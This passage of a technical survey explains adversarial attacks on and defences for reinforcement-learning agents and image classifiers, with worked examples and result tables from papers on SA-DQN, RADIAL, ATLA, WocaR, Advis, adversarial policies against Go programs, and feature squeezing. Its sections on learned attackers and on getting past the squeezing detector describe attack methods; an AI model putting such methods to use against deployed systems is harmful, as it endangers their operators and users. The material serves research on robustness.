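Here a\* is the action the agent prefers on the clean observation, and c is a small positive constant. The penalty reaches its minimum of −c when a\* leads every alternative by at least c on every permitted observation.

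Suppose an agent values two actions at 5.0 and 4.6, and a permitted perturbation can move each estimate by up to 0.3. The attacker can lower the first to 4.7 and raise the second to 4.9, so the agent switches. The agent is certain to keep its original choice only if the gap exceeds 0.6, twice the most that each estimate can move. Training can widen the gap or make the network less sensitive to perturbations. If each estimate could move by only 0.1, the gap of 0.4 would be enough.

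A policy-gradient agent that controls a robot usually outputs the mean μ of a bell-shaped distribution over actions, with a spread Σ. For such agents the penalty measures how far the attacker can move the mean, relative to the spread:

½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

If an action has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker can move its mean by 0.1, the penalty is 0.02, so D is at most 0.1. Like the second term in TRADES, the penalty compares two outputs of the same network, so it needs no label.

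Both penalties are calculated from the worst ŝ. Zhang and colleagues either searched for it with gradient methods or used convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs for every perturbation within the budget. They called the resulting agents SA-DQN and SA-PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

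The SA-DQN penalty has an awkward side effect when two actions are almost equally good. If the values in the example were 5.0 and 4.95, the penalty would rise from 0.2 to 0.55, although a switch would now cost the agent almost nothing. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL, avoids this by multiplying each overlap by the difference in value between the actions:

adversarial loss = Σ (difference in Q) × max(0, upper limit of the other action − lower limit of the chosen action + margin)

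The loss multiplies the difference between two actions' Q-values by the amount their ranges overlap under perturbation, plus a margin of half that difference. Suppose a perturbation can move each Q-value by up to 0.3. If the values are 5.0 and 4.6, the better action can fall to 4.7 and the worse one can rise to 4.9, so the loss is 0.4 × (4.9 − 4.7 + 0.2) = 0.16. If the values are 5.0 and 4.95, the loss is only about 0.03. Training therefore concentrates on cases where switching to the worse action would do more harm.

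Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on four Atari games, with a ten-step PGD attack on every frame. They had trained the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents for a budget of 1/255, so the last two columns show attacks stronger than any the agents were built for:

| Game | Agent | Clean reward | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
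| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
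| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Both defences kept almost all of their reward under perturbations no larger than those used in training. Without an attack, SA-DQN earned 12 per cent less reward than an undefended agent in Freeway and 7 per cent less in BankHeist, while RADIAL lost little or nothing.

However, PGD is a weak test of an agent, because it tries to change the action whether or not the new action is worse. In Freeway, the attacked RADIAL agent scored slightly higher than the undisturbed one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also estimated a greedy worst-case reward. At each step they computed which actions the attacker might be able to trigger, and made the agent take the one it rated lowest. An ordinary actor-critic agent earned 1,103 in BankHeist under PGD at 1/255, almost as much as without an attack, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0.5. The 0.5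 may be too pessimistic, because the computed limits are loose for networks not trained with them, but a good score under PGD still doesn't show that an agent is robust.

### Training against a learned attacker

Four members of the same team developed a much stronger attack for testing agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. The attacker sees the true state, chooses a false observation to show the agent, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker without access to the agent's parameters or gradients.

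The experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A four-legged robot called Ant earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack, which made it stop moving. The learned attacker made it run backwards, for a reward of −872. SA-PPO agents were more robust, but they also lost more reward than earlier tests had suggested. The SA-PPO Ant earned 2,511 under the learned attacker, compared with 3,412 under the earlier attack.

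Part of the weakness lies in the policy itself, and a smoother network cannot remove it. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small grid with traps, where the agent used a lookup table instead of a neural network. An attacker could repeatedly send the agent into a trap by shifting its apparent position by one cell. A policy with a small memory avoided almost all the harm, because past observations and moves contain clues to the true position that a single false observation lacks.

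Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), follows from these two results. It trains the attacker against the current agent, then the agent against the current attacker, and repeats. The best version gave the agent memory through a recurrent network (an LSTM) and kept a smoothing penalty like SA-PPO's. The table gives each method's clean reward and its lowest reward under six kinds of attack, which included hundreds of separately trained attackers. The budget is an l-infinity limit on changes to the robot's normalised sensor readings. Each method's figures come from the agent with median robustness out of 21.

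| Robot | Budget | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Neither the smoothing penalty nor ATLA with memory was enough alone. Without the penalty, ATLA with memory earned a reward of only 716 under attack on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO, which uses the penalty without ATLA, lost half of the clean reward, and combining the two methods recovered most of that loss.

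### Staying away from dangerous situations

ATLA roughly doubles the cost of training, because the attacker needs its own experience of the environment. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, worked out how to estimate the worst case without training an attacker. Their method, WocaR, first uses convex relaxation to find A(s′), the set of actions that a permitted perturbation could make the agent take in the next state. It then trains a second critic on the equation

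Q_worst(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ]

This is the usual equation for Q-values, except that the attacker chooses the next action from those it can make the agent take. Convex relaxation may include actions that no real attack could produce, so the estimate may be too low.

Suppose a robot has two routes home. The first is worth 10 but passes beside a bomb, and an attacker could make the robot step onto it, an action worth −20. The second is worth 9, and the worst action an attacker could cause there is worth 8. A smoothing penalty makes the step onto the bomb harder to trigger but does not encourage the robot to change route. WocaR compares the worst cases, −20 and 8, and favours the second route. It also applies a smoothing penalty, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ most in value, such as those in Pong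 where the ball is close to the paddle.

Liang and colleagues tested Atari agents against PA-AD, an attack in which a learned attacker decides which action it wants from the agent and a gradient step finds the perturbation that produces it. With a budget of 3/255, the results in BankHeist were:

| Agent | Clean reward | Reward under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,308 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 489 |
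| RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 754 |

The same SA-DQN agent earned 1,176 under PGD, more than twice its reward under PA-AD. Training took about 18 hours for WocaR, 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN. On three of the four MuJoCo robots, WocaR needed half as many training steps as the ATLA methods. A Walker2d robot trained with WocaR lowered its body, while one trained against a PA-AD attacker hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues took the hopping as a possible sign of overfitting to that attacker.

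### Adversarial importance sampling and a harder test

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, dispensed with the second critic as well. Their method, Advis, reuses the episodes that the agent collects in ordinary training. For every action the agent took, it computes the probability of that action under a worst-case policy, which makes good actions as unlikely as the budget allows and bad ones as likely. It then weights each episode by

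weight = product over all steps of [ worst-case probability of the action ÷ probability when the agent took it ]

and averages the weighted returns to estimate what the agent would earn under attack.

Suppose the agent has recorded two episodes of two steps each, with returns of 10 and 2, for an average of 6. Under the worst-case policy, each action in the first episode is half as likely as before, and each action in the second is 1.5 times as likely. Each episode's weight is the product of these ratios over its two steps, so the weights are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The estimated return under attack is (0.25 × 10 + 2.25 × 2)/2 = 3.5. Training raises this estimate or narrows the gap between it and the ordinary return.

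The technique's weakness is that weights multiply across steps. A ratio of 1.1 at every step becomes nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, so one episode can outweigh all the others. Andam and colleagues limit this by weighting short stretches of an episode, increasing the budget gradually during training, and using estimators that divide by the sum of the weights. With similar batch sizes, training took about a quarter less time than with SA-PPO and 40 per cent more than with ordinary PPO.

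Andam and colleagues' evaluation may matter more than their method. A learned attacker's strength depends heavily on its training settings, and they found that the settings that worked best against one defence often worked poorly against another. Earlier studies used roughly 30 to 200 attackers for each agent, so some agents may have looked robust only because nobody had tuned an attacker for them. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 per agent. The table gives clean reward, then reward under the strongest attacker, with the same budgets as before. SA-Reg is the smoothing penalty of SA-PPO, and PA-ATLA is ATLA with a PA-AD attacker.

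| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

WocaR came last on all three robots, although it had led its own comparison. Andam and colleagues tested each method without the smoothing penalty that earlier work had added to several of them, and ATLA had done best with that penalty. They also rewrote the code for every method after finding that published versions sometimes differed from the papers. The published WocaR code, for example, lacked the weighting by importance. The poor results could come from stronger attackers, the missing penalty or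 the new code. They left out a 2025 method, Adversarial Counterfactual Error, because it had not converged after 2 million training steps.

Advis had the highest reward under the strongest attacker on every robot, though its designers ran the comparison. On Walker2d, it beat SA-Reg only against about the most damaging 2 per cent of attackers. When rewards were averaged over a wider group of attackers, SA-Reg did better.

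### Filtering without retraining

Some designers leave the policy unchanged and filter its observations. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, trained an ordinary DQN agent to drive in a highway simulator, where each observation is a grid of 25 numbers. Three filters process each observation separately, and the agent acts on the average of their outputs. The first adds a little random noise, the second is an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct clean observations), and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation found in clean data.

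The fast gradient sign method cut mean reward on the highway from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. No single filter raised the reward above 7.15, but the average of all three raised it to 18.38 and lowered the collision rate to 0.09. In a simpler merging task, the same average raised reward from 2.90 to 11.49, close to the 11.93 the agent earned without an attack. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter compensates for the failures of the others, but did not test this.

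These figures are not comparable with those for robust training. Mohan and colleagues give no value for ε, and they computed the attack on the policy alone, without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation. Mohan and colleagues also did not measure how much the filters reduce performance when there is no attack.

### Overcaution and other kinds of change

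A policy that ignores its observations trivially minimises the smoothing penalty, because it never shifts when they are perturbed. The random policy in the three-state example does this, and its value is 50 in all circumstances. Real agents can drift in this direction. The 2021 SA-PPO agent on HalfCheetah earned between 3,028 and 3,632 whatever the attacker did, while an ordinary agent earned 7,117 without an attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to its highest setting on Hopper, reward without an attack dropped to 1,436, less than half the usual figure.

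Training on worst-case observations did not always reduce clean reward. On Humanoid, a robot with 376 numbers in its observation, the 2020 version of SA-PPO raised clean reward from 5,271 to 6,624, perhaps because a steadier policy is easier to learn when there is so much to observe. RADIAL avoided most of SA-DQN's drop in clean reward in Freeway, and ATLA with smoothing recovered most of the drop in HalfCheetah. So some of the overcaution came from particular designs rather than from robustness itself.

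The 2026 results suggest that defending against attacks still lowers reward when there is no attack. On Hopper, Advis scores 955 points lower than SA-Reg without an attack and 441 points higher under the strongest attack. If every attack were that strong, Advis would earn more on average only when attackers struck in more than about 68 per cent of episodes. The break-even point is 46 per cent on Walker2d and 28 per cent on HalfCheetah. Few robots face attacks that often, so the case for Advis depends on how much worse a collapse is than a mediocre run.

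A second objection is that these defences may make agents more fragile to changes that the budget does not cover. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the brightness, contrast and rotation of game screens and added artefacts like those of image compression. None of these changes depends on the agent's policy, and an ordinary camera fault could cause some of them. Under these changes, agents trained with the SA penalty or RADIAL lost more reward than agents with ordinary training.

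Oikarinen and colleagues had already acknowledged that RADIAL addresses only norm-bounded perturbations. They argue that the method needs only bounds on the network's outputs, which other researchers have derived for rotations and colour changes, but they left this extension to future work. They also have some evidence that robust training need not make an agent generalise worse. On unseen levels of the game Fruitbot, a RADIAL agent and an ordinary one both earned a reward of 26.1 without an attack. Under a PGD attack of size 5/255, the RADIAL agent earned 25.8 and the ordinary one 8.5. However, new levels don't test whether an agent can handle a tilted or darkened screen, and in another game, Jumper, RADIAL reduced the reward without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels.

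## Training agents against a hostile opponent

An observation attack requires access to the agent's sensors or their data. A pedestrian near a self-driving car lacks this access, as do most jammers, so they can affect the agent only by acting in the environment they share with it. To prepare an agent for this kind of attack, researchers train it alongside an opponent that is also learning.

### An adversary that pushes

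Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out to solve a problem in robotics, not security. A robot trained in a simulator often fails in a place where the friction or its own weight is slightly different. They reasoned that such differences act on the robot like extra forces, so a robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes should also cope with a slippery floor. They therefore trained a second agent, the adversary, to do the pushing. At each step both agents see the state and act, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, which makes this a zero-sum game. Training looks for

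max over μ of [ min over ν of the expected return when the robot follows μ and the adversary follows ν ]

This is the min-max formula from image training, with a learned policy ν replacing the search over pixels. As in ATLA, the robot and the adversary take turns training while the other stays fixed, until neither improves. If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to counter only that adversary's strategy.

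Pinto and colleagues tested this on five MuJoCo tasks, in which the adversary pushed at chosen points such as Hopper's foot. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, whereas it could have countered a push the other way by slowing down.

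For each task, 50 robots were trained with an adversary and 50 without. Even when tested without an adversary, the robots trained with one had a higher average reward on every task except balancing the pole, which both groups mastered. Their best HalfCheetah scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the other group, and their best Walker2d scored 5,854, compared with 5,418, but their best Hopper and Swimmer were about 1 per cent worse. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with new adversaries trained against the finished robots, although these applied the same kinds of force as the adversaries used in training.

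The adversary should stay slightly stronger than the agent it trains, but a zero-sum reward does not ensure this. The designer has to choose how hard the adversary may push, because one that is too strong always wins and the agent learns nothing. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a zero-sum adversary nearly always does best by pushing at full strength, and proposes rewarding it partly for restraint. Huang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) that the zero-sum game can make agents overcautious and training unstable. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, warns that the adversary may stop improving, which leaves the robot overfitted to a weak opponent.

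### An adversary that takes the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's own action. They defined two kinds of action-robust decision process, in which a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence:

- In the probabilistic kind, the environment carries out the adversary's action instead of the agent's with probability α.
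- In the noisy kind, the environment always carries out a blend, (1 − α) × the agent's action + α × the adversary's action.

Suppose α is 0.1, the agent chooses a motor force of +1, and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic process, the motor delivers +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, like an occasional shove. In the noisy process, it delivers 0.8 every time, as if the robot were heavier than expected. The average force is 0.8 in both cases, but the best responses can differ. Tessler and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is always optimal in the probabilistic process, whereas in the noisy one the agent may have to randomise.

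In their MuJoCo tests, both kinds of training beat ordinary training on most tasks, with and without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because its adversary was too strong for that task. But *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later reported that the probabilistic version lacked robustness, and a 2025 comparison found that action-robust training could ruin a robot's ordinary performance.

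That comparison comes from Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, whose own method trains no adversary. Like WocaR, it adds a second critic that estimates the worst case:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [ min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here δ is a change to the next action a′, with an l-infinity norm of at most ε, and PGD searches for the worst such change. The policy then maximises a weighted average of the critic's ordinary and worst-case estimates. Suppose one action is worth 10 ordinarily and 2 in the worst case, and another is worth 8 ordinarily and 7 in the worst case. With equal weights they score 6 and 7.5, so the agent learns to prefer the second. When improving one estimate would lower the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

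The table gives reward without an attack, then under the most damaging attack Nie and colleagues tried. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for robot control, and the third column shows its results when random noise is added to its actions during training. For each figure, the fourth column shows the better result from Tessler and colleagues' two versions.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
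|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The new method did best on all four robots and did not reduce reward in the absence of an attack. Its robustness is still modest. The attack removed about three quarters of its reward on three of the four robots, and on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, training with random noise came within about 10 per cent of its score under attack. The attack relied on the same kind of worst-case critic as the defence, so an attacker trained by reinforcement learning might do more harm.

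### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that an opponent can beat a capable agent without touching it. They attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against versions of one another. Self-play resembles adversarial training, so these robots should have been hard to beat. The games included a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line.

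The attacker could play against the victim any number of times but could not see its parameters. Because the victim's policy was fixed, the attacker again faced an ordinary MDP. It trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker won 47 per cent of games and the adversarial one won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over. Unusual behaviour alone does not explain this, since a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move each won less than 1 per cent of games.

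To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose share of wins rose to 78 per cent, but won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. Its posture worked like an adversarial example, but was created by moving a body instead of editing pixels.

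The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In the sumo game, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two others. It also won much less often when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose positions take fewer numbers to describe.

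Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary as a defence. This cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing normal and adversarial opponents reduced the forgetting, although the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining had apparently stopped the sight of a strange opponent from disrupting the runner's play, but left the runner vulnerable to a physical obstacle.

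### Go programs after the attack

These runners were not especially skilled, and greater skill might have protected them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the size of the search is measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

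The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did no search. The team added a rule that prevented early passing, repeated the attack, and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million. This "cyclic" attacker loses to amateurs, and human experts can copy its strategy.

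Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because the programs are very strong, an attacker has few legal moves, and a person can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

The first defence was the work of KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution, which processes the board locally, was the reason for misjudging large rings. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each:

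| Defence | Attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
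| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs. The developer added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to another cyclic attacker.

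The transformer's result shows that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program trained only against an opponent with the same weakness never has that weakness exposed.

The nine-round defence was the most effective. Its program beat the attackers it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time, and the separately trained attacker almost always lost once the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Yet the attacker that won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move took less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program. All nine attackers used rings that differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences unimportant, but the program had to learn them almost one at a time.

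A similar cycle has since appeared in robot software. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents spent eight rounds writing attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. New attacks defeated earlier defences, later defences partly countered them, and at one stage the attackers began to target the newest defence. This evidence is weaker because each robot had only one run and the opponents were programs rather than trained policies.

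### More opponents, and more varied ones

Fixing an agent's weaknesses one at a time may fail because the agent meets too few kinds of opponent. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this explanation in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* by training an agent against a population of opponents. The opponents had the same design and goal and differed only in their random starting parameters. Czempin and Gleave then trained new attackers and counted how many training steps they needed to outplay the agent.

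In Laser Tag, a grid game where two players try to tag each other with a beam, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat an agent trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many when the agent had trained against a population of 80 opponents. In Simple Push, a game with only a few strategies, training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against 16, and attackers had to train for at least as long as the victim had.

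Population training made attacks harder but did not prevent them. In Laser Tag, attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. With n opponents, the defence also takes n + 1 times as much computing as self-play, or 81 times as much with 80. Czempin and Gleave argue that defenders often have more computing power than attackers and can limit how often anyone queries the agent. This argument is stronger for a program that runs on a company's servers than for one that anybody can download and practise against.

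Czempin and Gleave describe a 2020 study by Vinitsky and colleagues, who trained robots against several adversaries that disturbed the physics. The robots overfitted less to any one adversary and did better on unfamiliar tests, though the benefit of adding adversaries soon levelled off. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines 43 fixed opponents with one that is still learning. The agent learns to exploit many styles of play by facing the fixed opponents, while the learning opponent penalises predictable play.

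The Go results neither confirm nor refute the case for variety, because all nine attackers build rings and are too similar to test it. The results suggest that producing varied attackers will take a lot of computing. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues want more efficient ways to generate attacks.

They also suggest updating the victim while the attacker is still learning. Every successful attack on the runners and on KataGo relied on practice against an unchanging victim. Gleave and colleagues considered this realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. However, freezing also gives an attacker as long as it needs to find existing faults.

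## Checking or cleaning the input

An operator can check or clean each input without changing the model, even in a system that is already in use or that somebody else trained. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, and because the model is trained in the usual way, it keeps most of its accuracy on clean inputs. A check can also raise an alarm, so a drone could return to base when it receives a suspicious image, or an online service could block the client that sent one. Attackers often need many attempts before one works, so an alarm is useful even if it catches only some of the failed attempts.

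### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs. A handwritten digit is as readable in pure black and white as in 256 shades of grey, but the extra shades give an attacker more room to work. Their detector removes some of this detail and checks whether the classifier changes its answer:

1. Run the classifier on the original image.
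2. Make several "squeezed" copies. One has fewer brightness levels. Another has gone through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. For colour photographs, a third copy averages similar-looking patches from a wider area.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and measure the l1 distance between its output and the original output, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities.
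4. Take the largest distance, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on the original image and (0.3, 0.7) on a squeezed copy. The distance between these outputs is |0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7| = 1.2, on a scale from 0 (identical outputs) to 2 (complete certainty in different classes). The detector would flag this image at the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, but not at their ImageNet threshold of 1.21.

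To reduce an image to eight brightness levels, the squeezer multiplies each pixel's brightness by 7, rounds to a whole number and divides by 7. A pixel at 0.30 becomes 2.1, which rounds to 2. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.33, it becomes 2.31 and still rounds to 2, so the change disappears. But a pixel at 0.35 becomes 2.45 and rounds to 2, while at 0.38 it becomes 2.66 and rounds to 3, so rounding turns a change of 0.03 into one of 0.14. Rounding is good at removing small changes to many pixels, unless the attacker aims to push pixels past the points where the rounded value changes. The median filter is better at removing large changes to a few pixels.

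Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 5 per cent of a training set of clean images would exceed it. This requires no adversarial examples. They then tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, all by attackers unaware of the squeezers:

| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
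| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from some of the most advanced attacks but only 21 per cent of those from the older fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that its examples are harder to detect because it makes larger changes to the image, and their squeezers work better on small ones.

The false-alarm rate also matters because most alarms can be false when adversarial images are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are adversarial. The detector flags about 85 of them and 488 of the clean images, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

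### Attackers who get past the squeezers

An attacker who knows about the squeezers needs an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way before and after squeezing, so that the comparison doesn't detect it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for such images by following the classifier's gradients on the original and the smoothed copy together. Rounding gives no useful gradient, since a tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same. They therefore left rounding out of the gradient calculation, checked each candidate image against it, and restarted the search from many random points.

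The attack succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image that He and colleagues tried. The altered CIFAR-10 images had an average distance score of 0.168, which made them less suspicious than the clean originals, which averaged 0.225. The squeezers did force the attacker to make larger changes, with an average l2 size of 0.60, compared with 0.21 against an undefended classifier, but the researchers considered both too small to notice.

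They also combined three unrelated detectors and treated an image as adversarial if any one of them flagged it. This raised the change needed for a successful attack only from 0.11 to 0.18. Examples built to fool one detector often fooled another, in up to 96 per cent of cases. The result casts doubt on Mohan and colleagues' suggestion, made for their highway agent, that several weak filters make up for each other's failures.

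Xu and colleagues replied that this attack had targeted an earlier version of their detector, with a threshold for digits about a hundred times looser than their final one. They ran the same attack code against their own digit classifier with the tighter threshold, and the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 68 per cent. Many of the successful images were unrecognisable or obviously altered. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Without this cap, randomly moving the cutoff between black and white lowered the success rate from 68 to 17 per cent, but an attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5 per cent.

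The reply is fair but covers only digits. The researchers could not run the attack on their full detector for colour photographs, because they had no version of the third squeezer that worked with the attack code. An attack that searched within the cap from the start might also have done better than one whose changes they clipped afterwards.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the full CIFAR-10 detector with attacks that took no account of the squeezers. They set existing attacks to produce more confident errors, which requires larger changes to the image. The success rate of one well-known attack rose from 32 to 96 per cent as the average l2 change grew from 0.27 to 1.42. A multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded every time with a change of about 0.07 to each pixel, a little more than twice the usual CIFAR-10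 budget. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal. Squeezing thus seems to force attackers to make larger changes, but not large enough to be obvious in a photograph.

### Purification with diffusion models

Squeezing discards detail by a fixed rule, whereas purification tries to rebuild the clean image. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the suspect image:

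noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

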